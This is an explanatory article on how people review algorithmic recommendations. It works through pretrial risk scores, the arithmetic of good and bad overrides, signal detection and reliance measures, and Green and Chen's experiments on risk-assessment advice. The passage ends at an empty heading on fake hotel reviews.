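# Why people struggle to judge algorithmic recommendations, and what this means for human review

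## What a human reviewer is expected to do

Many institutions now let an algorithm recommend and a person decide. A radiologist reads a brain scan on which software has marked a suspected bleed. A child-protection worker sees a predicted risk before choosing which families to investigate, and a judge sees a score before deciding whether to release a defendant. Researchers say these arrangements have a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person, the reviewer, must approve or make each decision that the algorithm informs. Institutions rely on the algorithm for consistency and on the reviewer to stop harmful recommendations.

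### A judge and a risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge must decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a scoring tool that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures built to inform that decision. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports that its developers worked from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. By December 2025, courts in 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts were using the PSA.

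The tool uses only nine factors, according to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the programme that helps courts adopt it. They are the defendant's age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed dates, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. The tool does not use race, gender, income, employment, family status or drug history, according to California Courts. Staff look up the factors in official records and add up points to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest.

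A local grid then pairs the two scores with a level of release, from no conditions to regular check-ins or closer monitoring. In its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research describes these levels as a starting point. It tells judges to weigh the charges, what the lawyers and any victims say, and the defendant's work, family and housing. The grid leaves out detention, which the judge decides separately under state law. The programme avoids calling the grid a "recommendation". Under a broad definition, though, a recommendation (or *advice*) is any score, prediction, classification or proposed action that an algorithm gives to the person making a decision. PSA scores are therefore recommendations in this sense.

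The scores do help predict what defendants will do. Severson and colleagues analysed 10,872 New Mexico felony cases and found that 90 per cent of defendants with the lowest risk score for missing court appeared, against 48.5 per cent of those with the highest. About 60 per cent of defendants in the highest-risk group for new arrests had no new arrest or charge. Even a well-made score is therefore wrong about many people, which leaves many errors for a reviewer to catch.

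Suppose police arrest a woman of 30 for shoplifting, and her only record is one old misdemeanour conviction. The points table in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives her one point on each scale, which converts to a score of 2 on both. Now suppose she had also missed two hearings one morning last year because she was in hospital. The hearings were for two minor cases, and the court had set them for the same hour. The judge issued a warrant, and prosecutors later dropped both cases.

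Under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), that morning counts as two missed court dates because staff score each case separately. Both count even though the cases were dismissed. The hospital stay does not change the count, because staff may use only administrative records, not what the defendant tells them. Two missed dates add four points to the scale for missing court and two to the scale for a new arrest. Her score for missing court rises from 2 to 5, and her score for a new arrest from 2 to 3.

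That is a large move. Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*, studied 8,486 decisions in a large county in the south-eastern United States. Judges there detained 30 per cent of defendants who scored 2 for missing court and 66 per cent of those who scored 5. (People with a 5 usually have worse records in other ways too, so the score need not have caused the whole gap.)

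### The five steps of review

Suppose the pretrial office, which scores the tool and advises the court, sees this woman's score of 5 and recommends detention. To protect her, the judge must notice that the recommendation may be wrong, assess it, decide to depart from it, choose something better, and have the power to put that choice into effect.

The mistake is hard to notice because a hospital patient's 5 looks the same as a 5 for someone who fled. *Contextual information*, a relevant fact about the case that the reviewer has and the algorithm lacks, would reveal it. The scoring manual allows staff to tell the judge about the hospital stay. If the pretrial officer forgets and the defence lawyer never asks, the judge has no reason to question the score. Even with the fact in the file, a reviewer may check too little, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias.

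A judge who hears about the hospital must still decide how much to adjust the score. A judge who thinks it excuses only one of the two missed dates will still picture a woman with a score of 4. To get back to 2, the judge has to know that the tool counted one morning twice and that both missed dates should be disregarded. Judges may well lack that knowledge, since Bechtel and colleagues cite interviews in which judges who used the PSA did not fully understand it.

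The judge must then decide whether to depart from the score, and may follow it even after correctly concluding that it is wrong. Eric Siddall, a Los Angeles prosecutor, told a reporter in 2017 that judges find it hard to go against such a tool because it is "couched in science" and they fear looking capricious. He spoke as an outsider, since his county did not use the PSA. Judges evidently do not always defer to the tool, though. In the county that Bechtel and colleagues studied, pretrial officers recommended detention for 78 per cent of defendants, but judges released 3,635 people against that advice and detained 352 whom the officers would have released.

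A judge who rejects a bad recommendation still has to decide what to order instead. If the judge sets money bail and the woman cannot pay it, she stays in jail, just as the pretrial office advised. Another option is close supervision. The matrix guide cites two studies in which supervising low-risk people either had no effect or was associated with worse results, while court-date reminders improved attendance by roughly 30 to 50 per cent. Releasing her with text-message reminders would probably be better than following the recommendation.

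The power to act is the easiest step to overlook because a judge plainly has it, but the pretrial officer does not. An officer who believes the hospital story and sees how badly the two missed dates distort the score must still enter them and can only tell the judge. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat this power as a general condition of oversight. They say an overseer needs both the understanding to see that action is called for and the control to take it, and they warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

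A failure at any one of these points lets the harmful recommendation through, and from outside it can be hard to tell which step failed. WGBH, in *Did a Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute to This San Francisco Man's Murder* (2017), reported a case in which the score was probably too low. Police had arrested Lamonte Mims, who was already on probation for a felony, for possessing a gun. A judge followed the PSA and released him with required check-ins. Five days later he and an accomplice robbed and killed a photographer, Edward French. (Both have since received life sentences, as the San Francisco District Attorney announced in *Fantasy Decuir and Lamonte Mims Sentenced to Life*.)

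The head of the organisation that ran the tool said her staff had miscounted Mims's earlier days in jail. Leaving out a jail sentence takes two points off the total for new arrests on the published points scale, which lowers that score by one step for all but the very highest totals. The judge should also have had Mims's criminal record, where the time in jail would normally appear. The court declined to discuss the case, so it is unclear whether the judge missed the discrepancy or saw it and trusted the score anyway.

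### Over-reliance and under-reliance

An *override* is any decision by the reviewer that departs from the recommendation, whether harsher or more lenient. Court researchers sometimes use the word more narrowly. Bechtel and colleagues, for example, use "override" only for harsher departures and call lenient ones "underrides". Overrides are neither good nor bad in themselves. *Over-reliance* means accepting a recommendation that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting one that is right.

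The same judge can over-rely on the tool in one case and under-rely on it in another. A judge who follows the mistaken score of 5 and jails the hospital patient is over-relying on the tool. If the judge then detains a man with an accurate low score because he dislikes the man's manner, that is under-reliance, since the man would have come back to court without trouble. Telling the judge to trust the tool less would help people like the patient and hurt people like the man, and telling the judge to trust it more would do the reverse. Both groups gain only if the judge gets better at rejecting wrong recommendations more often than right ones. This ability is called *discrimination between good and bad advice*, and is unrelated to unequal treatment of groups.

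For the same reason, a count of overrides cannot show whether review is working. Judges in the south-eastern county agreed with the pretrial officers 53 per cent of the time, which could happen whether they were reviewing shrewdly or departing at random. To find out, someone has to establish which recommendations were wrong, and that takes some care with risk scores. A score based on a data error, like the one in San Francisco, is wrong whatever happens next. A score can also follow the rules correctly and still misdescribe the person, as with the woman in hospital.

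Outcomes are a rougher guide. In closed cases, 17 per cent of the people whom judges in that county released against the officers' advice were arrested again before trial, compared with 7 per cent of those whom the officers had also wanted to release. The advice therefore sorted people by risk to some degree. But most of those released against it were not arrested again before trial, and nobody can observe what the people who stayed in jail would have done if released.

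### Three reasons for having a reviewer

Institutions want more from a human reviewer than catching errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and traces the demand for human oversight to several worries about governments using algorithms. One is that algorithms make mistakes and can be biased against women, minorities and people on low incomes, so a person should act as quality control.

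Reviewers are also expected to respond to individual circumstances, which fixed rules cannot do. They weigh matters that the algorithm ignores, even when its prediction is sound. For example, a defendant with no record who faces a charge of first-degree violence scores very low on the PSA. The score may be a fair estimate of the risk, but a judge may still want stricter conditions because of what is at stake if it proves wrong. How much weight to give the charge is a policy question, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research has given courts different answers. Its matrix guide lets courts advise judges to consider a higher release level for certain violent charges, but its *Responsible Use of the PSA* opposes automatic increases based on the charge and leaves the decision to the judge in each case.

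The last reason concerns the person the decision affects. Green connects human oversight with dignity and due process, which includes the chance to inspect and challenge a decision. A defendant can address a judge and ask for reasons, and the public can blame the judge. After the San Francisco killing, French's partner said the judge should be held accountable, although the staff who entered the data had made the known mistake.

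A reviewer can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. A judge who listens carefully and explains every ruling gives defendants someone answerable, but errors still get through if the judge never spots a faulty score. An auditor who corrects the data without explaining anything to defendants catches errors but gives them no one answerable. The experiments and field studies discussed below mainly test whether reviewers catch errors, because researchers can count how many wrong recommendations a reviewer rejects but have no comparable measure of dignity.

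For this narrower purpose, the central question is whether reviewers can tell good recommendations from bad ones well enough for review to prevent harm. Green, quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*, argues that many of these decisions rest on statistical predictions, and that since people are not very good at making such predictions, there is little reason to expect them to evaluate predictions well. This argument has force but is not conclusive, because a judge who learns about the hospital stay can correct the score without being any better than the algorithm at forecasting who will miss court.

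## When an override helps: the arithmetic of review

A judge who corrects the hospital patient's score helps one defendant. But over a whole caseload, the same judge will also reject some correct scores, so review reduces harm overall only if the corrections prevent more harm than the mistaken overrides cause. This arithmetic is easiest to follow in tasks where doctors can later confirm the right answer, such as finding bleeds on brain scans.

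### Repaired cases and spoiled cases

Suppose software labels each scan "bleed" or "no bleed", and a radiologist accepts or overrides the label. Because there are only two possible labels, overriding a wrong label always corrects it, and overriding a right one always creates an error. Let *e* be the software's error rate, the share of its labels that are wrong. Let *h* be the share of wrong labels that the radiologist overrides, and *f* the share of right labels they override.

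Without review, accuracy is 1 − *e*. The radiologist's good overrides repair a share *h* × *e* of all cases, and the bad ones spoil a share *f* × (1 − *e*). Review therefore raises accuracy only if

*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove the same condition in different notation in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. People are more accurate than the algorithm exactly when their correct overrides outnumber their wrong ones.

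Suppose software labels 1,000 scans and gets 10 per cent of them wrong. A radiologist then overrides 60 per cent of the wrong labels and 10 per cent of the right ones. The radiologist is six times as likely to override a wrong label as a right one, but there are 900 right labels and only 100 wrong ones. The radiologist therefore corrects 60 labels but introduces 90 errors, and accuracy falls from 90 per cent to 87 per cent.

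Dividing both sides of the condition by 1 − *e* gives the upper limit on *f*. This limit falls as the algorithm improves, which makes a better algorithm harder to review usefully. For a radiologist who catches 60 per cent of errors when the software mislabels 10 per cent of scans, the limit is 0.6 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 6.7 per cent. If the software mislabels only 2 per cent, the limit drops to about 1.2 per cent, or one right label in about 80. A radiologist who still rejected 10 per cent of right labels would repair 12 cases in every 1,000 and spoil 98, and accuracy would fall from 98 per cent to 89.4 per cent. With software that is wrong 40 per cent of the time, the same habits would repair 240 cases, spoil 60 and raise accuracy from 60 per cent to 78 per cent.

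Real reviewers show the same pattern. Schoeffer and colleagues calculated the good and bad overrides in two earlier experiments. In one, participants guessed people's occupations with help from an algorithm that was wrong 43 per cent of the time. The figures imply that participants who saw no explanations overrode about half of the wrong recommendations and a third of the right ones. Although they were poor at telling the two apart, accuracy rose from 57.1 per cent to 59.5 per cent because there were so many errors to catch. If the algorithm were wrong 10 per cent of the time, overriding at the same rates would correct 50 cases in 1,000 and spoil 300.

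The other experiment, by Liu and colleagues in 2021, used an algorithm that was right about 67 per cent of the time. In one version, participants overrode roughly 13 per cent of its wrong recommendations and 15 per cent of its right ones, and their accuracy was about six percentage points lower than the algorithm's.

### When one mistake costs more than another

Accuracy counts all wrong decisions equally, but most institutions would consider some worse than others. A missed bleed can kill a patient, while a false alarm may lead only to a second scan. Suppose the software's mistakes are mostly missed bleeds and the radiologist's bad overrides are mostly false alarms, so the hospital counts an uncaught error as twice as bad as a spoiled case.

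Without review, the 100 errors cause 200 units of harm. With review, the 40 remaining errors cause 80 units and the 90 spoiled cases cause 90, for a total of 170. The radiologist has reduced harm even though accuracy fell. In general, if an uncaught error causes *c* times as much harm as a spoiled case, review helps when *c* × *h* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*).

Review breaks even at *c* = 1.5, where the good done by repairing 60 cases equals the harm done by spoiling 90. Whether review helps therefore depends heavily on *c*, which someone has to choose. The better the software, the higher *c* must be for review to help. If only 2 per cent of labels are wrong, an uncaught error has to be more than eight times as bad as a spoiled case before this radiologist does more good than harm.

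Someone may instead think that jailing a harmless defendant is worse than releasing a risky one. They will see it as a serious mistake when a judge overrides sound advice to release.

### What the override rate leaves out

The radiologist in the example changed 150 labels out of 1,000. A colleague who changes 150 labels at random, without looking at the scans, corrects 15 errors and spoils 135 right labels, so accuracy drops to 78 per cent. An ideal reviewer making 150 changes could correct all 100 errors and spoil only 50 right labels, which would raise accuracy to 95 per cent. At worst, all 150 changes would spoil right labels, and accuracy would be 75 per cent. The override rate is 15 per cent in every case, so a law could not use it to test whether a review was genuine.

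In a few extreme cases, the override rate alone limits how much a reviewer can help. Schoeffer and colleagues show that reviewers who override too often cannot improve on the algorithm, however skilled they are. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, anyone who overrides more than 200 must introduce more errors than they correct. Someone who overrides only 10 can correct at most 10 of the 100 errors.

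Random overriding lowers accuracy on average, but in a small sample it can look like skill. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a person who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones. If an algorithm gets seven out of ten recommendations right and this person follows seven at random, they have an 18 per cent chance of beating it. If it gets 60 out of 100 right and they override five at random, the chance is 31 per cent, because only three of the five overrides need to be correct. Experiments in which people rarely depart from the advice can therefore make useless review look helpful.

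### Separating discrimination from willingness to override

The number of good and bad overrides a reviewer makes depends on how well the reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones and how readily the reviewer overrides. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s for tasks such as hearing a faint tone, has a separate measure for each.

The theory assumes that every recommendation leaves the reviewer with some amount of doubt. Wrong recommendations cause more doubt on average, but the amounts overlap, so some right labels look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer overrides whenever the doubt passes a personal threshold. The measure *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the average doubt that wrong recommendations cause and the average doubt that right ones cause, in standard deviations. Its formula is

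*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

where *z* turns a share into a position on the normal bell curve. A share of 50 per cent becomes 0, 60 per cent becomes about 0.25 and 10 per cent becomes about −1.28. The radiologist's *d′* is therefore 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. The colleague who overrides at random has equal values of *h* and *f*, which gives a *d′* of zero.

A cautious reviewer could tell right labels from wrong ones as well as the radiologist does, but override only when in strong doubt. If this reviewer overrides 30 per cent of wrong labels and 2 per cent of right ones, *d′* is also about 1.5.

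| Reviewer (1,000 scans, 100 wrong labels) | *h* | *f* | Repaired | Spoiled | Final accuracy | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 60% | 10% | 60 | 90 | 87% | 1.5 |
| Random colleague | 15% | 15% | 15 | 135 | 78% | 0 |
| Cautious reviewer | 30% | 2% | 30 | 18 | 91.2% | 1.5 |

The cautious reviewer catches half as many errors as the radiologist and still improves on the software. So the radiologist is overriding too readily for software this accurate, and would do better by overriding less often. Fewer overrides would also bring the random colleague closer to 90 per cent, but never above it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) conclude that when errors follow no pattern a person could detect, the person should always follow the algorithm if it is better than they are on average, and never if it is worse.

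A better threshold makes little difference once the software is very accurate. With a *d′* of 1.5 and an error rate of 2 per cent, even the best possible threshold corrects only about eight errors in 10,000 cases and introduces about five. That calculation assumes that doubt follows two bell curves of equal width, but contextual information can break this assumption in the reviewer's favour. A judge who learns that a defendant was in hospital has nearly conclusive evidence about that defendant's score and none about other defendants' scores. If the judge overrides only in such cases, *h* will be low, but *f* will be close to zero, so review can help even when the algorithm is very accurate.

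Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this theory to oversight in general. They argue that oversight depends on reliably detecting errors. They distinguish *sensitivity*, which is how well people detect errors, from *response bias*, which is how inclined people are to report an error given the same evidence. The distinction matters for improving review because telling reviewers to intervene more often changes their response bias but not their sensitivity.

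Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors. Until somebody chooses a standard of fairness, nobody can say which recommendations are wrong in this sense, and *e*, *h* and *f* have no values.

### When the advice is a probability

Many algorithms give a probability instead of a label, so a reviewer can accept part of the advice. Researchers measure how much the reviewer accepts with the *weight of advice*, which is the distance a person moves from their own first estimate towards the algorithm's, divided by the distance between the two estimates. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of missing court, a tool puts it at 60 per cent, and the judge settles on 40 per cent. The judge has moved 20 of the 40 points between the estimates, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if the judge ignored the tool and 1 if the judge adopted its figure.

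The weight measures how far someone moved toward the advice, but not whether moving was wise. To measure discrimination between good and bad advice, a researcher has to compare the weights a person gives to each. Someone who gives both a weight of 0.5 is not discriminating at all.

To find out whether the final estimates are any good, researchers need to compare them with what happened. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts, does this by squaring the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. If the defendant misses court, the judge's 40 per cent scores (0.4 − 1)², or 0.36. If the defendant appears, it scores 0.4², or 0.16. Lower is better, and only the average over many cases means much. (Ben Green and Yiling Chen used the score to grade people who made forecasts with help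 from a risk tool.)

Suppose the judge sees ten such defendants, and four of them miss court. The judge's own estimate of 20 per cent would have had an average Brier score of 0.28. The tool's estimate of 60 per cent would have had the same score, because it was as far above the true rate as the judge's was below it. The compromise of 40 per cent scores 0.24, which is better than either. But the judge gave all ten defendants the same estimate and did not identify any bad recommendations.

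### Better accuracy without better review

The same thing can happen with yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a radiologist working alone labels 80 per cent of scans correctly. The hospital buys the software that gets 90 per cent right, and the radiologist starts accepting every label. Accuracy rises by ten percentage points and *h* is zero. An experiment comparing people with and without advice would correctly show a clear benefit, but the hospital could have had all of it without a reviewer. To learn what review adds, researchers must compare the accuracy of the reviewed labels with that of the software alone.

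A change to the system can mislead in the same way. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an algorithm that is right 70 per cent of the time and people who follow half of its recommendations at random, which makes them 50 per cent accurate. Adding either of two kinds of explanation raises their accuracy to 60 per cent. With the first, people follow only 30 per cent of recommendations and catch every error, but also reject many correct recommendations. With the second, they follow 90 per cent, catch no errors, and override only correct recommendations. A designer who looked only at accuracy would think the two explanations equally good.

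### Measures of appropriate reliance

*Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers disagree on how to measure it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 papers from 2020 to 2025 that measured it by what people did, and excludes work that only asked people how much they trusted a system. The review found three approaches, which differ in how they treat a person's first opinion.

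Ten of the papers take what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final decision. Accepting a wrong recommendation therefore counts as over-reliance, regardless of what the person would have decided alone. The shares *h* and *f* fall under this view. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, who have people decide both before and after seeing the advice. The remaining two use the "dominance" view of Cabitza and colleagues, which also involves comparing the two decisions, but to determine whether the technology's influence was beneficial or detrimental.

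The approaches can classify the same event differently. Suppose a radiologist misses a bleed, the software misses it too, and the radiologist keeps the original answer. On the traditional view, this is over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case because the radiologist was already wrong and nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect. Schoeffer and colleagues add a fourth definition, that people under-rely if they follow fewer recommendations than the algorithm gets right. By that definition, the radiologist who accepted 850 labels when 900 were right was under-relying, even though 40 of the accepted labels were wrong.

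Schemmer and colleagues count only cases where the person and the advice disagree, because a person who accepts sound advice that matches their own opinion has shown no ability to judge advice. They use two measures. *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person switches to the advice when the person was initially wrong and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often a person keeps their own answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect reviewer would score 1 on each.

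Schemmer and colleagues tried this on 200 people who had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, using reviews chosen so that the algorithm was right about half of them. Among participants who got the advice without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 30 per cent and relative self-reliance 72 per cent. They therefore switched to wrong advice 28 per cent of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. Schemmer and colleagues read the 72 per cent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these participants mostly kept their own answers whether the advice was right or wrong. Their accuracy was 55.5 per cent before the advice and 53.9 per cent after it.

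Schemmer and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" only for cases in which a person with advice is more accurate than either the person or the algorithm alone. Their participants did not meet that standard, and neither does the radiologist with 87 per cent, even if the hospital's costs make that radiologist's work worthwhile. Gaube and colleagues' standard can include such cases, because they judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. The radiologist achieves the second by catching 60 errors, but not the third.

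Perfect accuracy is too strict a target for any of these measures when neither the person nor the algorithm has enough information to settle every case. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) replaces it with the best result achievable by combining the person's own prediction with the algorithm's recommendation. A reviewer who falls short of that benchmark has wasted available information.

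Both this benchmark and the measures of Schemmer and colleagues require a record of the person's opinion before they saw the advice. Experimenters can ask for it, and in 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made a first decision and could then revise it. But courts and hospitals often show the recommendation from the start. Asking first may also change the result, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, because people can become attached to their initial answer. Outside the laboratory, *h* and *f* are usually more practical, provided someone can establish which recommendations were wrong.

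That condition is hardest to meet for language models. Raees and Papangelis note that most existing measures assume a fixed right answer and a choice between accepting and rejecting. Generated text often involves neither. For example, a model's summary of a patient's records may be accurate except for one wrong dose. A doctor who corrects the dose and keeps the rest has accepted part of the recommendation and overridden part of it, which a single count of overrides can't record.

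## Experiments that test whether people can tell good advice from bad

To count good and bad overrides, researchers need cases whose outcomes they already know, such as old court files, loan records and test results. Participants read a case, see an algorithm's recommendation and give their own answer. The researchers then compare both the answer and the recommendation with the actual outcome.

Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) reports one of the most detailed experiments of this kind. The paper sets three standards for people who use a risk score. Their predictions should be more accurate with the score than without it. They should know how well they and the algorithm are performing, and rely on the algorithm accordingly. They should also use it in the same way regardless of the race or gender of the person being assessed.

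### Forecasting defendants and borrowers

Green and Chen first built two algorithms. One estimated the chance that a defendant released before trial would miss court or be arrested again, either of which they call a violation. They built it from the records of 47,141 released defendants in large American counties, about 30 per cent of whom had a violation. It used five facts: age, type of offence, previous arrests, previous convictions and whether the defendant had missed court before. The other algorithm estimated the chance that a borrower would default on a loan, using seven facts, including income, credit score and interest rate. They built it from 206,913 loans that the company Lending Club issued in 2015, about 26 per cent of which ended in default.

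The *AUC*, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well such an algorithm ranks people. If we pick one defendant at random from those who had a violation and one from those who did not, the AUC is the probability that the algorithm gave the first a higher risk than the second. Tossing a coin would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The pretrial algorithm had an AUC of 0.66, so it ranked about two in three pairs correctly. The loan algorithm's AUC was 0.71. Green and Chen describe the pretrial algorithm's accuracy as comparable to that of tools used in American courts, including the PSA.

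The researchers then recruited 1,156 people for the pretrial task and 732 for the loan task through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each participant saw 40 cases from a pool of 300 and estimated the risk in steps of ten percentage points. Participants in the pretrial task also saw the defendant's race and gender, which the algorithm did not use. Participants earned a larger bonus for more accurate predictions.

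Participants worked under one of six conditions, which Green and Chen assigned at random. In the Baseline condition they saw no advice. In the Prediction condition they saw the algorithm's estimate as a plain percentage. The other four conditions each changed how that percentage reached them:

- **Default:** the form already contained the algorithm's estimate, and participants could change it.
- **Update:** participants gave their own estimate, then saw the algorithm's and answered again.
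- **Explanation:** participants also saw which facts had pushed the algorithm's estimate up or down.
- **Feedback:** after each answer, participants learned what the defendant or borrower had actually done.

### Better than working alone, worse than the algorithm

Green and Chen graded each forecast by subtracting its Brier score from 1, so a higher number is better and 1 is perfect. Across all six conditions, participants averaged 0.768 on pretrial cases, against 0.803 for the algorithm. On loans they averaged 0.793, against 0.823.

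| Who made the forecasts | Pretrial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without advice (Baseline) | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People with the plain percentage (Prediction) | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who answered first (Update) | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| People who learned outcomes (Feedback) | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Someone who always answers 30 per cent | 0.781 | 0.806 |

Advice helped in every condition except Feedback on pretrial cases, where participants did no better than people without advice. No group did as well as the algorithm.

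The Update condition closed the most of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm, with 60 per cent on pretrial cases and 82 per cent on loans, compared with 46 and 68 per cent for the plain percentage. Some of this benefit came from practice. Even before they saw the advice on a case, Update participants made better estimates than the Baseline group (0.772 against 0.750 on pretrial cases), apparently because they had learned from the algorithm's earlier estimates what a reasonable figure looks like. The Default and Explanation conditions did not differ significantly from the plain percentage.

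Feedback made people worse at using the advice. In the pretrial task, 43 per cent of participants who received feedback matched the algorithm's estimate on their first case, but an average of 26 per cent did so on later cases. Their answers moved towards 0 and 100 per cent. Many seem to have started guessing whether the defendant would have a violation instead of estimating the probability. An answer of 0 per cent earns the lowest possible score if the defendant then misses court.

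The last row of the table is calculated from the share of bad outcomes in each pool of 300 cases, which was 32.3 per cent for defendants and 26 per cent for borrowers. Someone who ignored every profile and always answered 30 per cent would have scored better than the people who saw the plain percentage, and roughly the same as the Update group on pretrial cases. The algorithm scores only about 0.02 better than this constant answer. Participants therefore lost much of their accuracy because their estimates were too high, too low or too extreme overall. Advice can correct these general errors without helping anyone recognise a bad recommendation.

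### Whether people knew how well they and the algorithm were doing

At the end, participants rated how confident they were in their own decisions and how accurate they thought the algorithm was, each on a five-point scale. Green and Chen compared these ratings with actual performance. They also tested whether people relied more on the algorithm when its predictions were better, using a measure of influence similar to the weight of advice. Each test has ten results, one for each of the five conditions with advice in each of the two tasks.

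| Relationship tested | As hoped | None found | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and own accuracy | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Rating of the algorithm and its accuracy | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Reliance on a prediction and its accuracy | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Participants who performed better were never more confident, and in the Default and Update conditions on loans, the more confident participants did worse. Participants also never rated the algorithm more highly when it was more accurate. They relied more on better predictions only in the Explanation condition on loans. On pretrial cases, they relied more on worse predictions when they saw the same kind of explanation or the plain percentage, and in the Feedback condition.

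Green and Chen conclude that people can't reliably do the checking that courts expect of them. In a short summary of their work, *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020), they warn of an "empty cycle of oversight", in which institutions adopt algorithms to improve on human decisions and then ask the same humans to oversee the algorithms.

### What an ideal judge could have noticed

Some of the results do not support so strong a conclusion. Everyone in a task saw the same algorithm, and its measured accuracy differed between participants only because each of them saw a different 40 cases. If the algorithm predicted a 30 per cent risk for every defendant, and about 30 per cent of defendants had violations, chance differences in the cases each participant saw would typically move its average score up or down by about 0.03. That is more than people's accuracy on pretrial cases improved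 when they were shown the plain percentage.

Participants outside the Feedback condition never learned what happened to anyone, so even an ideal judge would have had almost no way to tell how well the algorithm did on the cases they drew. The lack of a relationship between ratings and accuracy in these groups is therefore no evidence of poor judgement, although it is odd that three of them rated the algorithm lower when it did better. The Feedback groups are a fairer test because they saw every outcome, and their ratings did not follow the algorithm's accuracy either. But those groups had only 210 and 113 people, and the accuracy they were rating varied little from person to person.

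A similar problem affects the test of reliance on single predictions. A prediction of 30 per cent scores 0.91 if the defendant has no violation and 0.51 if there is one. If 30 per cent is the right estimate for each of 100 defendants, given what anyone knows about them, thirty will have violations. The algorithm will score badly on those thirty, even though its estimate was as good for them as for the other seventy. An ideal judge who knew only the same facts would adopt the 30 per cent estimate for all 100. That judge's reliance would show no relationship to the scores, and participants' reliance showed none in six of the ten combinations.

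The three reversed results may also have a mundane explanation. Correct estimates near 50 per cent score worse on average than correct low estimates. A correct estimate of 50 per cent scores 0.75 on average, while one of 10 per cent scores 0.91. If participants followed the algorithm more readily when it reported a high risk, they would appear to prefer its worse predictions. The regression Green and Chen describe relates reliance only to the prediction's score, so it can't rule this out.

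The algorithm was imperfect, so it must have made some errors that a person could in principle find. But participants had very little to help them find these errors, because they read only the same facts as the algorithm, plus race and gender. They had no lawyer to tell them about a hospital stay, for example. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about reviewers who have contextual information.

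The result for confidence is more reliable. Green and Chen adjusted it for the algorithm's score on the same cases, which removes much of the luck. People also differ in how well they forecast, so anyone with insight into their own ability could have shown it.

Participants still lost accuracy by departing from the advice. A participant who realised that they had no way to spot errors could have copied every prediction and scored about 0.803 on pretrial cases. The participants failed to recognise that they had little to add, which is different from overlooking visible mistakes.

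Green and Chen acknowledge that their results don't show how judges or loan officers behave. Their participants were lay people, who on average rated their familiarity with criminal justice at just under three out of five.

### Different treatment of Black and white defendants

Participants in the pretrial task used the algorithm differently depending on the defendant's race, although one argument for human oversight is that a person can correct an algorithm's bias. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than the Baseline group's average, people who saw the plain percentage moved halfway towards it for Black defendants but only 12 per cent of the way for white defendants. The gap was in the same direction in all five conditions with advice and was statistically significant in three. When the algorithm's estimate was lower, it influenced predictions about white defendants more, but the gaps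 were smaller and only the one in the Update condition was significant.

Participants also tended to give higher estimates than the algorithm for Black defendants and lower estimates for white defendants. The difference was largest in the Feedback condition, where their estimates were on average 1.3 percentage points above the algorithm's for Black defendants and 2.8 points below for white defendants.

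An earlier experiment, summarised in Green and Chen's 2020 paper, had a similar result. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than the one people would have made alone, it had about 26 per cent more influence on predictions for Black defendants than for white defendants. When the estimate was lower, its influence was similar for both groups.

These figures are averages over defendants with different records. Black defendants in the sample averaged 4.6 previous arrests and white defendants averaged 2.2, so participants may have been reacting partly to the records. That would still be a problem, because the algorithm had already counted those arrests.

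Asking people for their own estimate first reduced both kinds of disparity. In the Update condition, the gap in upward influence fell from 0.38 to 0.07, and the gap in departures from the algorithm fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6. Part of the drop in the influence gap may come from how Green and Chen measured influence, because in this condition they compared people with their own first answers, not with the Baseline group. But they measured departures the same way in every condition, and that gap also shrank by about three-quarters.

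### Fake hotel reviews

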